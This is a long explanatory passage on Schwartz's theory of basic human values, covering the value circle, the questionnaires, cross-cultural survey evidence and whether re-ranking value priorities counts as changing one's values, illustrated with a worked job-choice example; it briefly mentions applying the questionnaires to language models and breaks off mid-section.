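# Is a change in value priorities a change of values? Schwartz's theory of basic human values and its use on language models

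## The ten values, the circle and the idea of priorities

Schwartz's theory of basic human values, from social psychology, is about the broad goals that people treat as important in their lives. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set it out in 1992. Its central claim is that people everywhere recognise the same ten or so values and differ mainly in how much each matters to them compared with the rest.

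Suppose Marta and Jonas work for the same firm, and both care about security and independence. The firm offers each of them a choice between a permanent post under a strict manager and an unsupervised freelance contract. Marta ranks security higher and takes the post, while Jonas ranks independence higher and takes the contract. Do they have different values? One could say no, because they care about the same things, or yes, because they choose differently when those things conflict. If Marta comes to put independence first ten years later, has she changed her values or only reordered them? Researchers who give Schwartz's questionnaires to language models face the same question when two versions of a model answer differently.

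### What Schwartz means by a value

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or other social entity, such as a group. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. Schwartz notes that security and independence are values by this definition, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not.

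*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a later chapter that Schwartz wrote for the designers of the European Social Survey, lists six features of values. A value is a belief tied to feeling, so people who prize independence become agitated when something threatens it. It refers to a desirable goal. It applies across situations, so honesty can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among strangers, whereas an attitude or a norm usually concerns a particular action or object. It also serves as a standard for judging actions, policies and other people. In a more recent summary, Schwartz adds that people mostly make these judgments without much awareness until a decision brings two cherished values into conflict.

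The last two features are the ones that matter for Marta and Jonas. The first is that people rank their values by importance, and this ranking, their value priorities, is part of what characterises them as individuals. The second is that the relative importance of several values guides action, rather than the importance of any one. Schwartz's example is going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Predicting whether someone will go therefore requires knowing how highly they rate the values they would be giving up, as well as how highly they rate tradition.

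In *Value Priorities and Behavior*, Schwartz (1996) goes further and suggests that values may play little role in behaviour except when they conflict, and that habit is enough the rest of the time. If so, Marta and Jonas might behave much alike on most days.

Schwartz tested the idea with Liron Natan and Gary Bornstein in a money game. Ninety students at the Hebrew University first rated 56 values. Each then learned that an unnamed member of the group was their partner, and chose one of three ways to hand out money. The cooperative choice gave the student 2.5 shekels (about a dollar) and the partner 2. The other two gave the student 3 and the partner 1, or the student 2.5 and the partner nothing. Students who gave more importance to benevolence tended to cooperate (a correlation of 0.38), and those who gave more importance to power tended not to (−0.37). Tradition and security, which have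 little to do with such a choice, had correlations near zero. Together, the six values the researchers had expected to matter accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in who cooperated.

That is a lot for a single act. But Schwartz picked the game because it removes most of the circumstances that usually outweigh people's values, so the figure is better evidence that priorities can guide a choice than of how much they guide ordinary choices.

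### The ten values

The six features define what a value is but don't specify which values exist. Schwartz derives these from three requirements that every human group has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of the group. People turn these requirements into goals that they can name and discuss. Hedonism, for instance, comes from biological needs alone. Conformity comes from the other two requirements, because social interaction and groups run smoothly only when people restrain impulses that would hurt others.

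| Value | Central goal | Items that express it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently; choosing, creating, exploring | Freedom, creativity, independence |
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerating and protecting all people, and nature | Equality, social justice |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is often in contact with | Helpfulness, honesty |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social norms | Politeness, obedience |
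| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Devoutness, humility |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself | Social order, family security |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Wealth, authority |
| Achievement | Personal success through competence that society recognises | Ambition, success |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life |
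| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Daring, a varied life |

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz distinguishes the values that look most alike. Achievement is about performing well in a concrete task, while power is about holding a dominant position in the wider social system. Conformity means deferring to people whose expectations may change, such as parents and bosses, while tradition means deferring to customs and ideas from the past. Benevolence and conformity can both make a person cooperative, but a benevolent person is motivated from within, while a conforming person wants to avoid trouble.

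Schwartz admits that nobody can settle definitively whether the list is complete. Researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought the survey had missed, and these correlated as expected with the existing ten values. The one serious candidate for an eleventh value was spirituality, the goal of finding meaning in life. Schwartz doubted that it follows from the three requirements, and so doubted that people recognise it in every culture.

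### Why neighbours agree and opposites conflict

The order of the rows in the table is not arbitrary. It follows the value circle, Schwartz's arrangement of the ten values by how well their goals go together, and the last row joins up with the first. (Tradition and conformity share one slice of the circle, with tradition on the outside, because both put social expectations above the self.)

The circle is based on how acting on one value affects the others. Someone who seeks personal success will often have less time and attention for people who need help, so achievement gets in the way of benevolence. Success also brings social standing, which makes further success easier, so achievement and power support each other. Two values sit closer together on the circle the more easily one act can serve both.

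Each pair of neighbours also shares a motive. Stimulation and self-direction share an interest in novelty and mastery. Self-direction and universalism both involve relying on one's own judgment and being comfortable with human diversity. Universalism and benevolence share a concern for others. Conformity and security both protect order. Schwartz points out that even security and power are both ways to control uncertainty.

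Two broad oppositions sum up the circle. The first is between openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) and conservation (security, conformity and tradition). It sets independent thought and readiness for new experience against order, self-restraint and the preservation of what exists. The second is between self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and it sets one's own success and dominance against the welfare of others. Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Marta and Jonas differ along the first opposition, since independence belongs to self-direction. Had they disagreed about conformity and security instead, they would probably have made the same choice most of the time, because both values belong to conservation.

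Neighbouring values shade into each other, so the borders between them are a matter of convenience. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, says that one can divide the circle into as many or as few values as is useful. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided it into 19. For example, they split universalism into tolerance, concern for equality and justice, and care for nature, and they split security into personal and societal security. They also added two values near the old borders, humility and "face", the protection of one's public image. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, found all 19 in the expected order around the circle, though their questionnaire measured only 15 of them reliably in the vast majority of groups. A finer division can reveal changes that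 a coarser one hides. For example, a person who came to care more about personal safety and less about public order might show no change if security were measured as a single value.

### Opposites that are not antonyms

A person can value both security and independence, even though the two sit on opposite sides of the circle. Someone who doesn't value security is indifferent to it, and may or may not value independence. Marta cares about independence a good deal, and could rate both goals near the top of any scale. It is hard to serve both with the same act, but Schwartz is explicit that people can and do pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings.

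Two values can be opposite on the circle even if their names are not antonyms. In *Basic human values*, Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007) used pairs of items from Schwartz's survey, including "honest" and "intelligent", which lie about 170 degrees apart. In the first of three experiments, 44 psychology students at Cardiff University rated the importance of one value and then immediately rated a second. They rated the second faster when it was close to the first on the circle or opposite it than when the two were unrelated. This would be expected if people store values in memory by how their goals help or hinder each other.

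"Wealth" might instead call up "authority" because the words are related in meaning. To test this, the third experiment also had 48 students judge how closely related in meaning the two values of each pair were. Relatedness in meaning did speed people up, but position on the circle still had an effect after controlling for it. The result is tentative, because the samples were small and came from a single university, and the students had spent five minutes reading the list of values beforehand. Still, it is evidence against the idea that the circle reflects only how the words are related in meaning.

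In *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018) stress that closeness on the circle is relative. Values near each other have more positive, or merely less negative, correlations than values further apart. In their data from 104 countries, openness to change and self-transcendence tended to correlate negatively, although they are adjacent on the circle.

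### The list, the structure and the priorities

Schwartz's theory describes a list of ten goals that people recognise, a structure of which goals go together and which conflict, and priorities, meaning how important each goal is to a given person relative to the others. In ordinary speech, "values" can refer to any of the three. Schwartz proposes that the list and the structure are close to universal and expects the priorities to vary a great deal.

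People who share the list of ten values have the same values only in a fairly weak sense. Schwartz writes that a value may be very important to one person and unimportant to another, and one of the questionnaires lets respondents mark a value as opposed to their own. Someone who despises power and someone who values it above everything else may have the same values only in the sense that both recognise power as a goal people pursue.

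The list and the structure matter more, however, as the basis for comparing priorities. Schwartz argues that differences in importance can be interpreted only because each value means much the same thing to the people being compared. If "security" meant a steady income to Marta and military strength to Jonas, it would make little sense to say that she ranks it higher than he does.

Suppose Marta comes to put independence above security. She still recognises both goals, and they still conflict when she gets a job offer. Only her priorities have changed. They could also change without reversing. If independence rose to just below security, she would still rank security first, but a smaller gain in freedom would be enough to tempt her away. A change of structure would be much stranger. It would mean, for instance, that security and independence had stopped competing for her, so that whatever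 made her safer tended to make her freer as well.

### How the two main questionnaires ask

The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) presents values by name, in a list of 56 or 57 abstract items, depending on the version. Each has a short gloss, such as "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". Respondents rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives on a nine-point scale from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important), 3 (important) and 6 (very important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Before rating a list, they choose its most and least important values, which gives them fixed points for rating the rest.

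This assumes that people have abstract values ready to report. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) avoids that assumption and doesn't mention that values are the topic. It uses short descriptions of people, such as "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her." For each one, respondents answer "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Respondents who say they are much like the person in this example score high on self-direction. Schwartz simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. The common versions have 21, 40 or 57 items, and the 57-item version measures the 19 values.

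Neither questionnaire makes people rank all their values, even though the theory is about priorities. Schwartz chose ratings because a full ranking forces people to separate values that matter equally to them and doesn't let them show that they reject a value. Rating is probably also closer to how people choose, since they focus on one value and are only loosely aware of the others. The drawback is that Marta can give security and independence a 6 each without saying which matters more, and researchers have to work out everyone's priorities from the ratings afterwards.

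## Surveys of people: shared values, different rankings

Schwartz claims that people share the same values but rank them differently. In surveys, researchers test the first claim by checking which ratings go together, such as whether people who care a lot about security also tend to care more about conformity and less about stimulation. They test the second claim by comparing people's ratings.

### How Schwartz tested the circle

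Between 1988 and 1993, researchers in 44 countries gave the SVS to 25,863 people, most of them schoolteachers or university students. Schwartz analysed each of the 97 resulting samples separately, which would reveal any place where the circle didn't hold.

The method, multidimensional scaling, turns correlations between ratings into a map. People who rate "an exciting life" highly tend to rate "a varied life" highly too, while ratings of "detachment" follow a different pattern. The computer represents each of the 56 items as a point and moves the points until items with high correlations lie close together and items with low or negative ones lie far apart. This calculation doesn't use Schwartz's theory. He applied the theory afterwards, by checking whether lines from the centre could divide the map into ten wedges, each containing mostly the items for one value, and whether the wedges came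 in the predicted order. If hedonism appeared between stimulation and self-direction, for example, swapping it with stimulation would restore the predicted order.

In the 1992 paper, Schwartz averaged the first 36 samples, and the resulting map matched the theory perfectly. Part of that match wasn't a prediction, because Schwartz had revised the theory after tradition turned up outside conformity, contrary to an earlier version. Averaging also removes whatever is peculiar to one country, so the 97 separate maps are a harder test.

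| What Schwartz looked for | Share of the 97 samples |
|---|---|
| Openness to change opposite conservation | 99% |
| Self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence | 97% |
| Every value in its own region, or sharing one with a neighbour | 84% |
| Every value in its own region | 29% |
| All ten values in exactly the predicted order | 10% |

The theory predicts the broad oppositions between values very well and the details much less well. Most misses were small, since the median sample needed 1.7 swaps to match the predicted order and 88 per cent needed fewer than five. Values that the data didn't separate were usually neighbours, as expected if neighbouring values overlap. Still, Schwartz accepts that the precise order of the ten values isn't universal.

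All but one of the samples came closer to the predicted order than a random arrangement would be likely to. That is an easy test to pass, because hardly anyone would expect values to fall in a random order. It matters more that no rival arrangement fitted the samples as well overall, and that the method could produce evidence against a proposed value. Spirituality, proposed as an eleventh value, formed its own region in only 42 per cent of samples, even after Schwartz relaxed the criterion.

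One weakness is that the researchers drew the boundaries themselves, knowing which items were supposed to fall together. At least two judges checked each map for groupings that the theory doesn't predict, which partly guards against this. The fit was also somewhat better in Western samples than in those from the Far East and South America, and every sample came from a literate culture.

### The average ranking

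The circle would look the same whether a country ranked benevolence first or last, so seeing how people rank the values requires a different comparison. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) used three sets of SVS data: representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, teachers from 56 and students from 54.

On average, benevolence came first in all three sets and power came last. Self-direction and universalism came second and third. Security, conformity and achievement were in the middle, followed by hedonism, then stimulation and tradition.

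Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each nation's average ratings of the ten values with the average for the other nations in the same set. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the two. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. The lowest correlation among the 13 representative samples was 0.80, for Chile.

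The main exceptions were the samples from black African nations. The average respondent there put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. For the African nations as a group, the mean correlation with the general pattern fell to 0.80 among teachers and 0.73 among students. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that large households with little privacy need conformity to run smoothly and give children few chances to develop an independent self. They didn't test this, and the African samples shared much more than household size.

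Schwartz and Bardi similarly explain the general pattern by what societies need. A society needs people to cooperate with those close to them, and to put effort into work and solve problems. It also has to let them satisfy some of their own desires. Benevolence serves the first need, which Schwartz and Bardi consider the most important. Self-direction helps people work well and enjoy it, without harming anyone else. Power tends to damage close relationships, though societies have to tolerate some of it to motivate people and justify their hierarchies. This explanation is plausible, but Schwartz and Bardi developed it after seeing the ranking, and they call it tentative.

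### Similar averages, different people

People can differ mainly in their priorities even though nations rank values so similarly, because averages can agree when individuals don't. Suppose that everyone in one town rates both security and self-direction 5. In a second town, half the people, like Marta, rate security 6 and self-direction 4, and the other half, like Jonas, do the reverse. Both towns average 5 on each value, but in the second town half the people put security first and the other half put self-direction first.

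A study of 329 Australian schoolchildren suggests how far individuals can differ from the average. In *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children*, Collins, Lee and colleagues (2017) showed children aged 5 to 12 sets of five short animations, each depicting a value, and asked which was most like them and which least. Each of 20 narrowly defined values appeared five times. Caring for others had the highest average score and dominance the lowest, much as in the adult surveys. But for each of the 20 values, including dominance, at least one child chose it as most like them three or more times out of five, and at least one other chose it as least like them four or more times.

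In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found more consensus than disagreement across countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines people's values. They examined three large data sets: SVS ratings by 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, PVQ answers from 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. Only conformity fit the pattern expected of a value that members of a culture share and that sets them apart from other cultures. Roughly 80 per cent of the variation in Geert Hofstede's dimensions of culture, which come from research on work and aren't the same as Schwartz's ten values, lies within countries. So we shouldn't expect to learn much from Marta's nationality about whether she would take the permanent post.

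National averages still differ in important ways, which a high correlation can hide. Benevolence is near the top almost everywhere and power is at the bottom, which pushes up the correlation between any two countries. Schwartz and Bardi give the example of American students, who ranked benevolence first. This doesn't show that they are unusually kind, because most people rank it first and the students' rating was only a little above the international average for students. They differed more on universalism, which they ranked seventh and rated 1.7 standard deviations below that average, and on achievement, which they rated 1.7 above it. Teachers in Singapore put power last, as people do nearly everywhere, so their low rating of self-direction, 1.5 standard deviations below the average for teachers, is far more informative.

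Age provides a cleaner example of people who share a circle but have different priorities. In *Age and Personal Values*, Borg, Hertel and Hermann mapped the values of six age groups separately, using complete answers from 50,408 people in 29 countries in the 2012 round of the European Social Survey. The maps were almost identical, and the positions of the values in each one correlated at 0.966 or higher with their positions in the map for the whole sample. But older people tended to give tradition more importance relative to their other values (a correlation of 0.33 with age) and stimulation less (−0.33). Because the survey compared different people of different ages, it can't show whether anyone's priorities changed as they grew older, and the older generation may always have cared more about tradition.

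### Is there a circle within each person?

All these maps come from correlations across people. People who give security more importance than average tend to give stimulation less. But the two values may not be opposed within any particular person, because a pattern across people can be absent, or even reversed, within each of them. For example, people who exercise a lot tend to have a lower resting heart rate than people who don't, but everyone's heart rate goes up during exercise.

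The same caution applies to comparisons between countries. In *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*, Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues point out that Schwartz uses one set of values to compare individuals and another to compare countries, based on separate analyses.

But Schwartz attributes the circle to conflicts that each individual faces. Ingwer Borg, Anat Bardi and Schwartz therefore looked for the circle using unfolding, a method that puts people and values on the same map. The more important a value is to someone, the closer that person's point lies to it. If the values form a circle and Marta's point is near tradition, it must also be near conformity and far from stimulation. Someone who rated tradition and stimulation at the top and everything between them at the bottom would not fit anywhere on the map.

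*Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) describes the five samples: 327 British psychology students, 69 other students in Britain, 2,261 British residents chosen to represent the population, 151 American adults and 75 students in Iran. The values formed a circle in every sample, with the people scattered inside it.

Unfolding can make data look more orderly than they are, though. Researchers turn ratings into distances by subtracting each rating from a constant, and Borg and Bardi warn that if the constant is very large, any ratings will fit, with the values in a ring and the people bunched in the middle. The original analysis used centred scores, for which there is no obvious constant. For uncentred ratings, the highest point on the scale is an obvious choice, so Borg and Bardi reanalysed the five samples using uncentred ratings and that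 constant. The circle still appeared, although the map now needed a third dimension to show how highly each person rated values in general. The choice of constant is therefore unlikely to have produced the circle.

But the method draws one circle for the whole sample and then finds the best place in it for each person, so even a perfect fit would not mean that each person had a circle of their own. The method can show that most people's ratings are compatible with a common circle, which correlations across people can't show. We still couldn't conclude from this that Marta comes to care less about security when she comes to care more about stimulation.

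Another test uses each person's ratings alone. If someone's values follow the circle, importance should fall steadily from their top value to the one opposite it, then rise again on the way back, like a wave. The psychologists Gollan and Witte drew up ten ideal waves, one peaking at each value, and measured how well each person's ranking matched the closest one. They counted a correlation of 0.5 or more as a good match. Collins and colleagues used the same test on the Australian children and concluded that the circle exists in individual children as well as in the group. But the cutoff is easy to meet, because a ranking needs to match only one of the ten waves. By a rough calculation, about a third of random rankings would pass.

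The most direct approach is to ask the same people repeatedly. *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (2021) reports a study with three overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults. At three points, five to seven weeks apart, participants filled in a version of the PVQ and then spent a week reporting how important various values were in what they were doing. Such data can show whether people tend to value stimulation less than usual at moments when they value security more. The study examined the structure of general values and of momentary values, each both within people and across people. All four structures were stable over time and resembled the circle to some degree, but all deviated from it somewhat.

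People don't necessarily notice these conflicts when they think about their own lives. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, asked 124 British undergraduates how important certain values had been to them in the past, were now and would be in future. Students who rated self-enhancement (such as wealth and success) and self-transcendence (such as equality and helpfulness) saw both as growing in importance throughout. Students who rated openness to change and conservation saw only openness to change as growing in importance, so students did not simply expect to care more about everything. A later study by the same researchers found signs that older people are more aware of the conflicts. These findings don't refute the circle, because people can be wrong about how their values will develop. But they suggest that merely imagining a future in which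 one cares about two opposing values may not bring out the conflict between them.

### Do the values mean the same thing everywhere?

The most serious objection to comparing rankings across cultures is that people may understand the words differently. Schwartz used the maps to check for this, since an item that expresses conformity in one country and something else in another should land in different parts of the circle. Of the 56 items, 44 landed in the region of the expected value in at least three quarters of samples. "Obedient" did so in 91 per cent. "Self-respect" was the least consistent item. Its most common location was the achievement region, where it landed in only 36 per cent of samples. Schwartz therefore advises researchers to compare groups only on items with a consistent meaning, and Schwartz and Bardi used 45 such items.

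A second worry is that the SVS is too abstract for some people. In six of 123 samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, Schwartz and Bardi could make out the two broad oppositions but not all ten values. They attributed this to the questionnaire, but that explanation could excuse any result that doesn't fit the theory, so it needed a separate test. Schwartz, Melech and colleagues tested it in *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values* by giving the less abstract PVQ to representative samples of 3,210 people in South Africa and 5,867 in Italy, and to 840 girls aged 13 and 14 in Uganda. They found a structure close to the theoretical one in all three countries. The Ugandan result matters most because the SVS had worked badly there.

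None of this fully answers the objection, because a similar map doesn't guarantee comparable ratings. Suppose a translator chooses a harsh word for "obedient", and everyone in the country therefore rates it one point lower. The correlations between "obedient" and the other items stay the same, so the map doesn't change, but conformity looks less important in that country than it is.

Schwartz and Bardi reply that the average ranking was similar across 39 language versions, each with its own words. They also split the items for each value at random into two shorter questionnaires, repeating this twenty times. After an adjustment for length, the average importance of the ten values in one half correlated with that in the other at 0.82 on average. This is good evidence that benevolence ranks above power in most countries. It is much weaker evidence about small differences, such as whether one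 country ranks security slightly higher than another, because some values moved by as many as two places in the random splits.

Two people have "the same values" in Schwartz's sense, then, if each value means roughly the same thing to both of them and supports or conflicts with roughly the same other values, however differently they rank them. Even this is a matter of degree. In a survey of two German cities, Borg and colleagues found that self-direction lay closer to benevolence and universalism for people over 65 than for people under 21. They think that for the older group, independence had less to do with excitement and more with being able to take responsibility for their own lives.

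## What makes a value system the same system

Marta can move independence above security and still recognise the same ten values, with the same conflicts between them. Whether her values have changed depends partly on what "values" means, and researchers have never settled on one meaning. Rohan (2000), in *A Rose by Any Name?*, called inconsistent definitions "epidemic" in this field. The choice of definition matters because people mostly talk about values to explain and predict choices, and some definitions are better for that than others.

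### Rokeach's two definitions

Milton Rokeach, an American psychologist whose work Schwartz built on, defined a value as an enduring belief that some way of behaving, or some end state, is preferable to its opposite. He defined a value system as an enduring organisation of such beliefs "along a continuum of relative importance". The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*'s entry *Values* quotes both definitions from Rokeach's 1973 book, *The Nature of Human Values*.

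To value honesty, in Rokeach's sense, is to prefer it to dishonesty, rather than to other values such as ambition or comfort. Values are compared with one another only in a value system. So when Marta moves independence above security, she still thinks that safety is better than danger and that freedom is better than being closely supervised. None of her values has changed in Rokeach's sense, but the way she organises them has.

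Rokeach thought that everyone has the same values and that people differ in how they rank them. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, explains that Rokeach listed 36 values: 18 end states, such as self-respect and pleasure, and 18 ways of behaving, such as politeness and courage. Rokeach thought that a person's hierarchy of values is a crucial part of who they are.

In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin start instead from how researchers measure values. They assume that people know their own values and can report them when asked. They therefore define value change as a change in a value's importance, which shows up as a changed rating or ranking on a questionnaire. By this definition, Marta has changed at least one of her values.

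A person's ratings of values can change while their ranking stays the same. If Marta used to rate security 6 and independence 4, and now rates them 7 and 5, she still ranks security higher. She may care more about both, or she may just be using the scale more generously.

Bardi and Goodwin's definition also covers changes that last only a few minutes. In one experiment they describe, American and Chinese participants did a task that got them thinking in terms of either "I" or "we", then filled in the SVS. Those who had thought in terms of "I" gave more importance to individualistic values. If the effect wore off within hours, it would be odd to say that they had acquired a different value system and then lost it. Bardi and Goodwin separate temporary from long-term change for this reason, and Rokeach's word "enduring" excludes such cases.

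Philosophers have tended to count re-ranking as one kind of value change. According to Nickel's *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (2025), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher did so in 1967, when he distinguished gaining or abandoning a value from "rescaling", in which some values gain or lose importance relative to others. He also included changes in the standard for having achieved a value, as when someone who used to feel secure with a month's savings now needs a year's. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, similarly distinguishes two kinds of value change, the modification of people's values "or of the prioritization of their values". On all these accounts, Marta's re-ranking is a value change, but a different kind from gaining or losing a value.

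### Three criteria

There are at least three ways to decide whether two people, or one person at two different times, have the same value system.

| Criterion | The systems are the same if | Marta, after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Same list | They contain the same values | Same system |
| Same structure | The same values support each other and the same values conflict | Same system |
| Same priorities | Each value has the same importance relative to the others | Different system |

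The list could mean all the values someone recognises, including those they reject, or only the values they hold. If it means only held values, someone can change their value system by ceasing to care about power. This is more sensible than counting every value a person has heard of, but whether the system has changed then depends on where we draw the line between caring and not caring. Someone whose SVS rating of power fell from 1 to 0 (not important) would have a new value system, but someone whose rating fell from 7 to 1 would not.

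If achievement no longer competed with helping others for someone, their values would have a different structure, even if they rated both as before. But Schwartz thinks the structure is nearly universal, so this criterion, like the list, would mean that most people have the same value system. It is also hard to apply to Marta alone, because researchers mostly find the circle by comparing many people's answers.

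All three criteria also depend on how finely one divides the values, so nobody can say whether a system is the same without first fixing the list of values. Engineers once designed cars mainly to protect the people inside them, but gradually paid more attention to cyclists and pedestrians. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) gives this as an example of a change in priorities, but adds that one could also treat safety as a single value that designers now specify differently. Both descriptions fit the facts. Similarly, a shift of concern from personal safety to public order is a change of priorities among Schwartz's 19 narrower values, but among his ten broad ones it is a change in what the person means by security.

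### Why priorities should count

If having the same list of values were enough to have the same value system, nearly everyone would have the same one, and hardly anyone could change it. Van de Poel (2022) points out in *Understanding value change* that Schwartz's theory leaves no room for new values, so only the relative importance of its ten values can change.

Perhaps people do all share one set of values for life, much as they share one set of basic emotions. We would then need another word for what differs between people and sometimes changes, and most of what psychologists have written about values would be about that instead.

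Schwartz and Marina Barnea compared the values of a representative sample of Jewish Israelis, surveyed in 1990, with the party each person had voted for two years earlier. They scored nine values, because benevolence and universalism didn't separate in these data. Supporters of Mapam and Ratz, two parties with similar platforms that emphasised civil liberties, gave tradition an average rating of 2.45, the lowest of their nine. Supporters of the religious parties gave it 5.49, the highest of theirs. The average across all nine values was about 4.1 in one group and 4.2 in the other, so a general tendency to give higher ratings doesn't explain the gap. The two groups recognise the same values, but it would be strange to say that they have the same value system.

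Schwartz and Barnea used people's values to pick the right party out of eight for 51 per cent of voters. This is a useful but modest improvement on always guessing Likud, the largest party in the sample, which would have been right about 40 per cent of the time.

A more basic reason to care about priorities is that most choices set at least two values against each other. Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, give the example of an employee whose superior asks for something the employee objects to. Complying serves conformity and security but violates self-direction, and refusing does the reverse.

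Suppose two employees face this request, and both care about obedience and about making up their own minds. The structure explains why they have a dilemma, but we can't predict what either will do from the structure or from their shared list of values. As with going to church, that depends on how much each value matters to them compared with the other.

Schwartz's money game, in which students could share with an unseen partner, gives some evidence that people behave this way. The separate correlations for benevolence and power don't show how the two values combine, so Schwartz also split the students into four groups, using the median on each value.

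| | Lower benevolence | Higher benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower power | 43% of 14 cooperated | 87% of 30 cooperated |
| Higher power | 35% of 31 cooperated | 43% of 14 cooperated |

Students who rated both benevolence and power highly cooperated no more often than students who rated both low. This would make sense if the gap between the two ratings matters more than how high either one is. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because students who rated power high and benevolence low should then have cooperated much less often than everyone else, but they cooperated only slightly less often than those two groups.

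The numbers are also small. Only six students in each group of 14 cooperated, and two or three more cooperators would have made the pattern less clear. Because the game compared different students with each other, it can't show that any of them would have played differently after a change of priorities.

### A weighted choice

An example with invented numbers shows how a change of priorities could affect a person's choices. It uses a weighted sum, a model that is common in decision analysis but is not Schwartz's own.

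Suppose Marta has three job offers and scores each from 0 to 5 for security and for independence. Offer X, a permanent post under a strict manager, scores 5 for security and 1 for independence. Offer Y, a two-year contract to run a project of her own, scores 3 and 5. Offer Z, temporary work through an agency, scores 2 and 2. She multiplies each score by the weight she gives that value, adds the two results and takes the offer with the highest total. The weights always add up to 1.

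| Weight on security / independence | Offer X | Offer Y | Offer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Marta takes the permanent post. If the weight on security falls to 0.6, she takes the contract. Security is still her more important value, so her ranking is the same, but her choice changes because the weight on security has fallen below two thirds, the point at which X and Y have the same total.

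If the weight on security falls by another 0.2, to 0.4, her ranking of the values reverses, but she still prefers Y to X and X to Z. If the contract fell through, she would still take the permanent post over the agency work, and would do so until the weight on security dropped below a quarter. The earlier change, which was the same size, altered her choice of job but not her ranking of the values.

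The order of someone's values is still informative. Exact weights take time and effort to get, so decision analysts often ask people only to rank what matters to them, then use a formula to turn the ranking into weights. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* evaluated three such formulae and found all of them surprisingly good at identifying the best option. The most accurate, called rank order centroid, averages all the weights consistent with the ranking. With two values, this gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and by those weights Marta should take the permanent post.

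But *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared the weights produced by eight methods with weights that people had given in real decisions. One of the methods that came closest on most measures makes each weight 0.716 times the one above it. With two values, the weights are about 0.58 and 0.42, and Marta should take the contract. Security ranks first in both cases, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which job she should take.

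We also can't infer a change of priorities from a change of choice. Suppose Marta's weights are still 0.8 and 0.2, but she has inherited a flat and no longer has to pay rent. The two-year contract now seems much less risky, so she scores it 4.5 for security instead of 3. Its total rises to 4.6, which beats the permanent post's 4.2. She now chooses the contract, as a more independent-minded person would have done before she inherited the flat, but she cares about security as much as she did then.

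The model assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another, which people often reject. For example, an employee who would refuse a shameful order at any salary would accept no amount of security in exchange for self-direction.

### Values as commitments

People who think this way may well deny that Marta has changed her values. On their view, a value is a commitment, and one can keep a commitment without putting it first. After she takes the contract, Marta still pays into a pension, reads the small print, and lies awake when a client is late with a payment. If someone told her that she no longer valued security, she could reasonably object that she had only decided what to give up when she can't have everything. Marta has not abandoned a value, which is what people often suggest in ordinary speech when they say that someone's values have changed.

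Rokeach's definition of a value supports her, because it requires only that she prefer security to insecurity. The job offers partly support her too. Offer Y is better than offer Z for both security and independence, so Marta will prefer it however she weights them, as long as she cares about at least one. When values don't conflict, knowing which ones a person holds can be enough to predict their choice.

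But a commitment that other values always outweigh is hard to distinguish from no commitment. If the weight on security fell to 0.05, Marta would still choose the safer of two otherwise identical jobs, but she would hardly ever meet two such jobs, and in every other case security would count for almost nothing. The commitment view is convincing for modest changes of priority and much less so for drastic ones. It also treats her values one at a time, and she can keep all her commitments while changing how they work together.

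The German philosopher Max Scheler separated values more radically from anyone's ranking of them. As Steinert recounts, he thought that values have a universal, unchanging order, with the agreeable at the bottom and the holy at the top. If he was right, people who re-rank their values see the true order better or worse than they did before, but the order itself has not changed. Scheler's claim is about what is in fact more important, whereas Schwartz's theory is about what people find important, which can change whether or not they are getting closer to the truth.

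### Near-ties and matters of degree

Another objection is that rankings change too easily to determine whether a value system is still the same. If Marta cares almost equally about security and independence, the two could swap places from one questionnaire to the next for trivial reasons. In the weighted sum, changing a weight from 0.51 to 0.49 would reverse her ranking without affecting any choice between the three offers.

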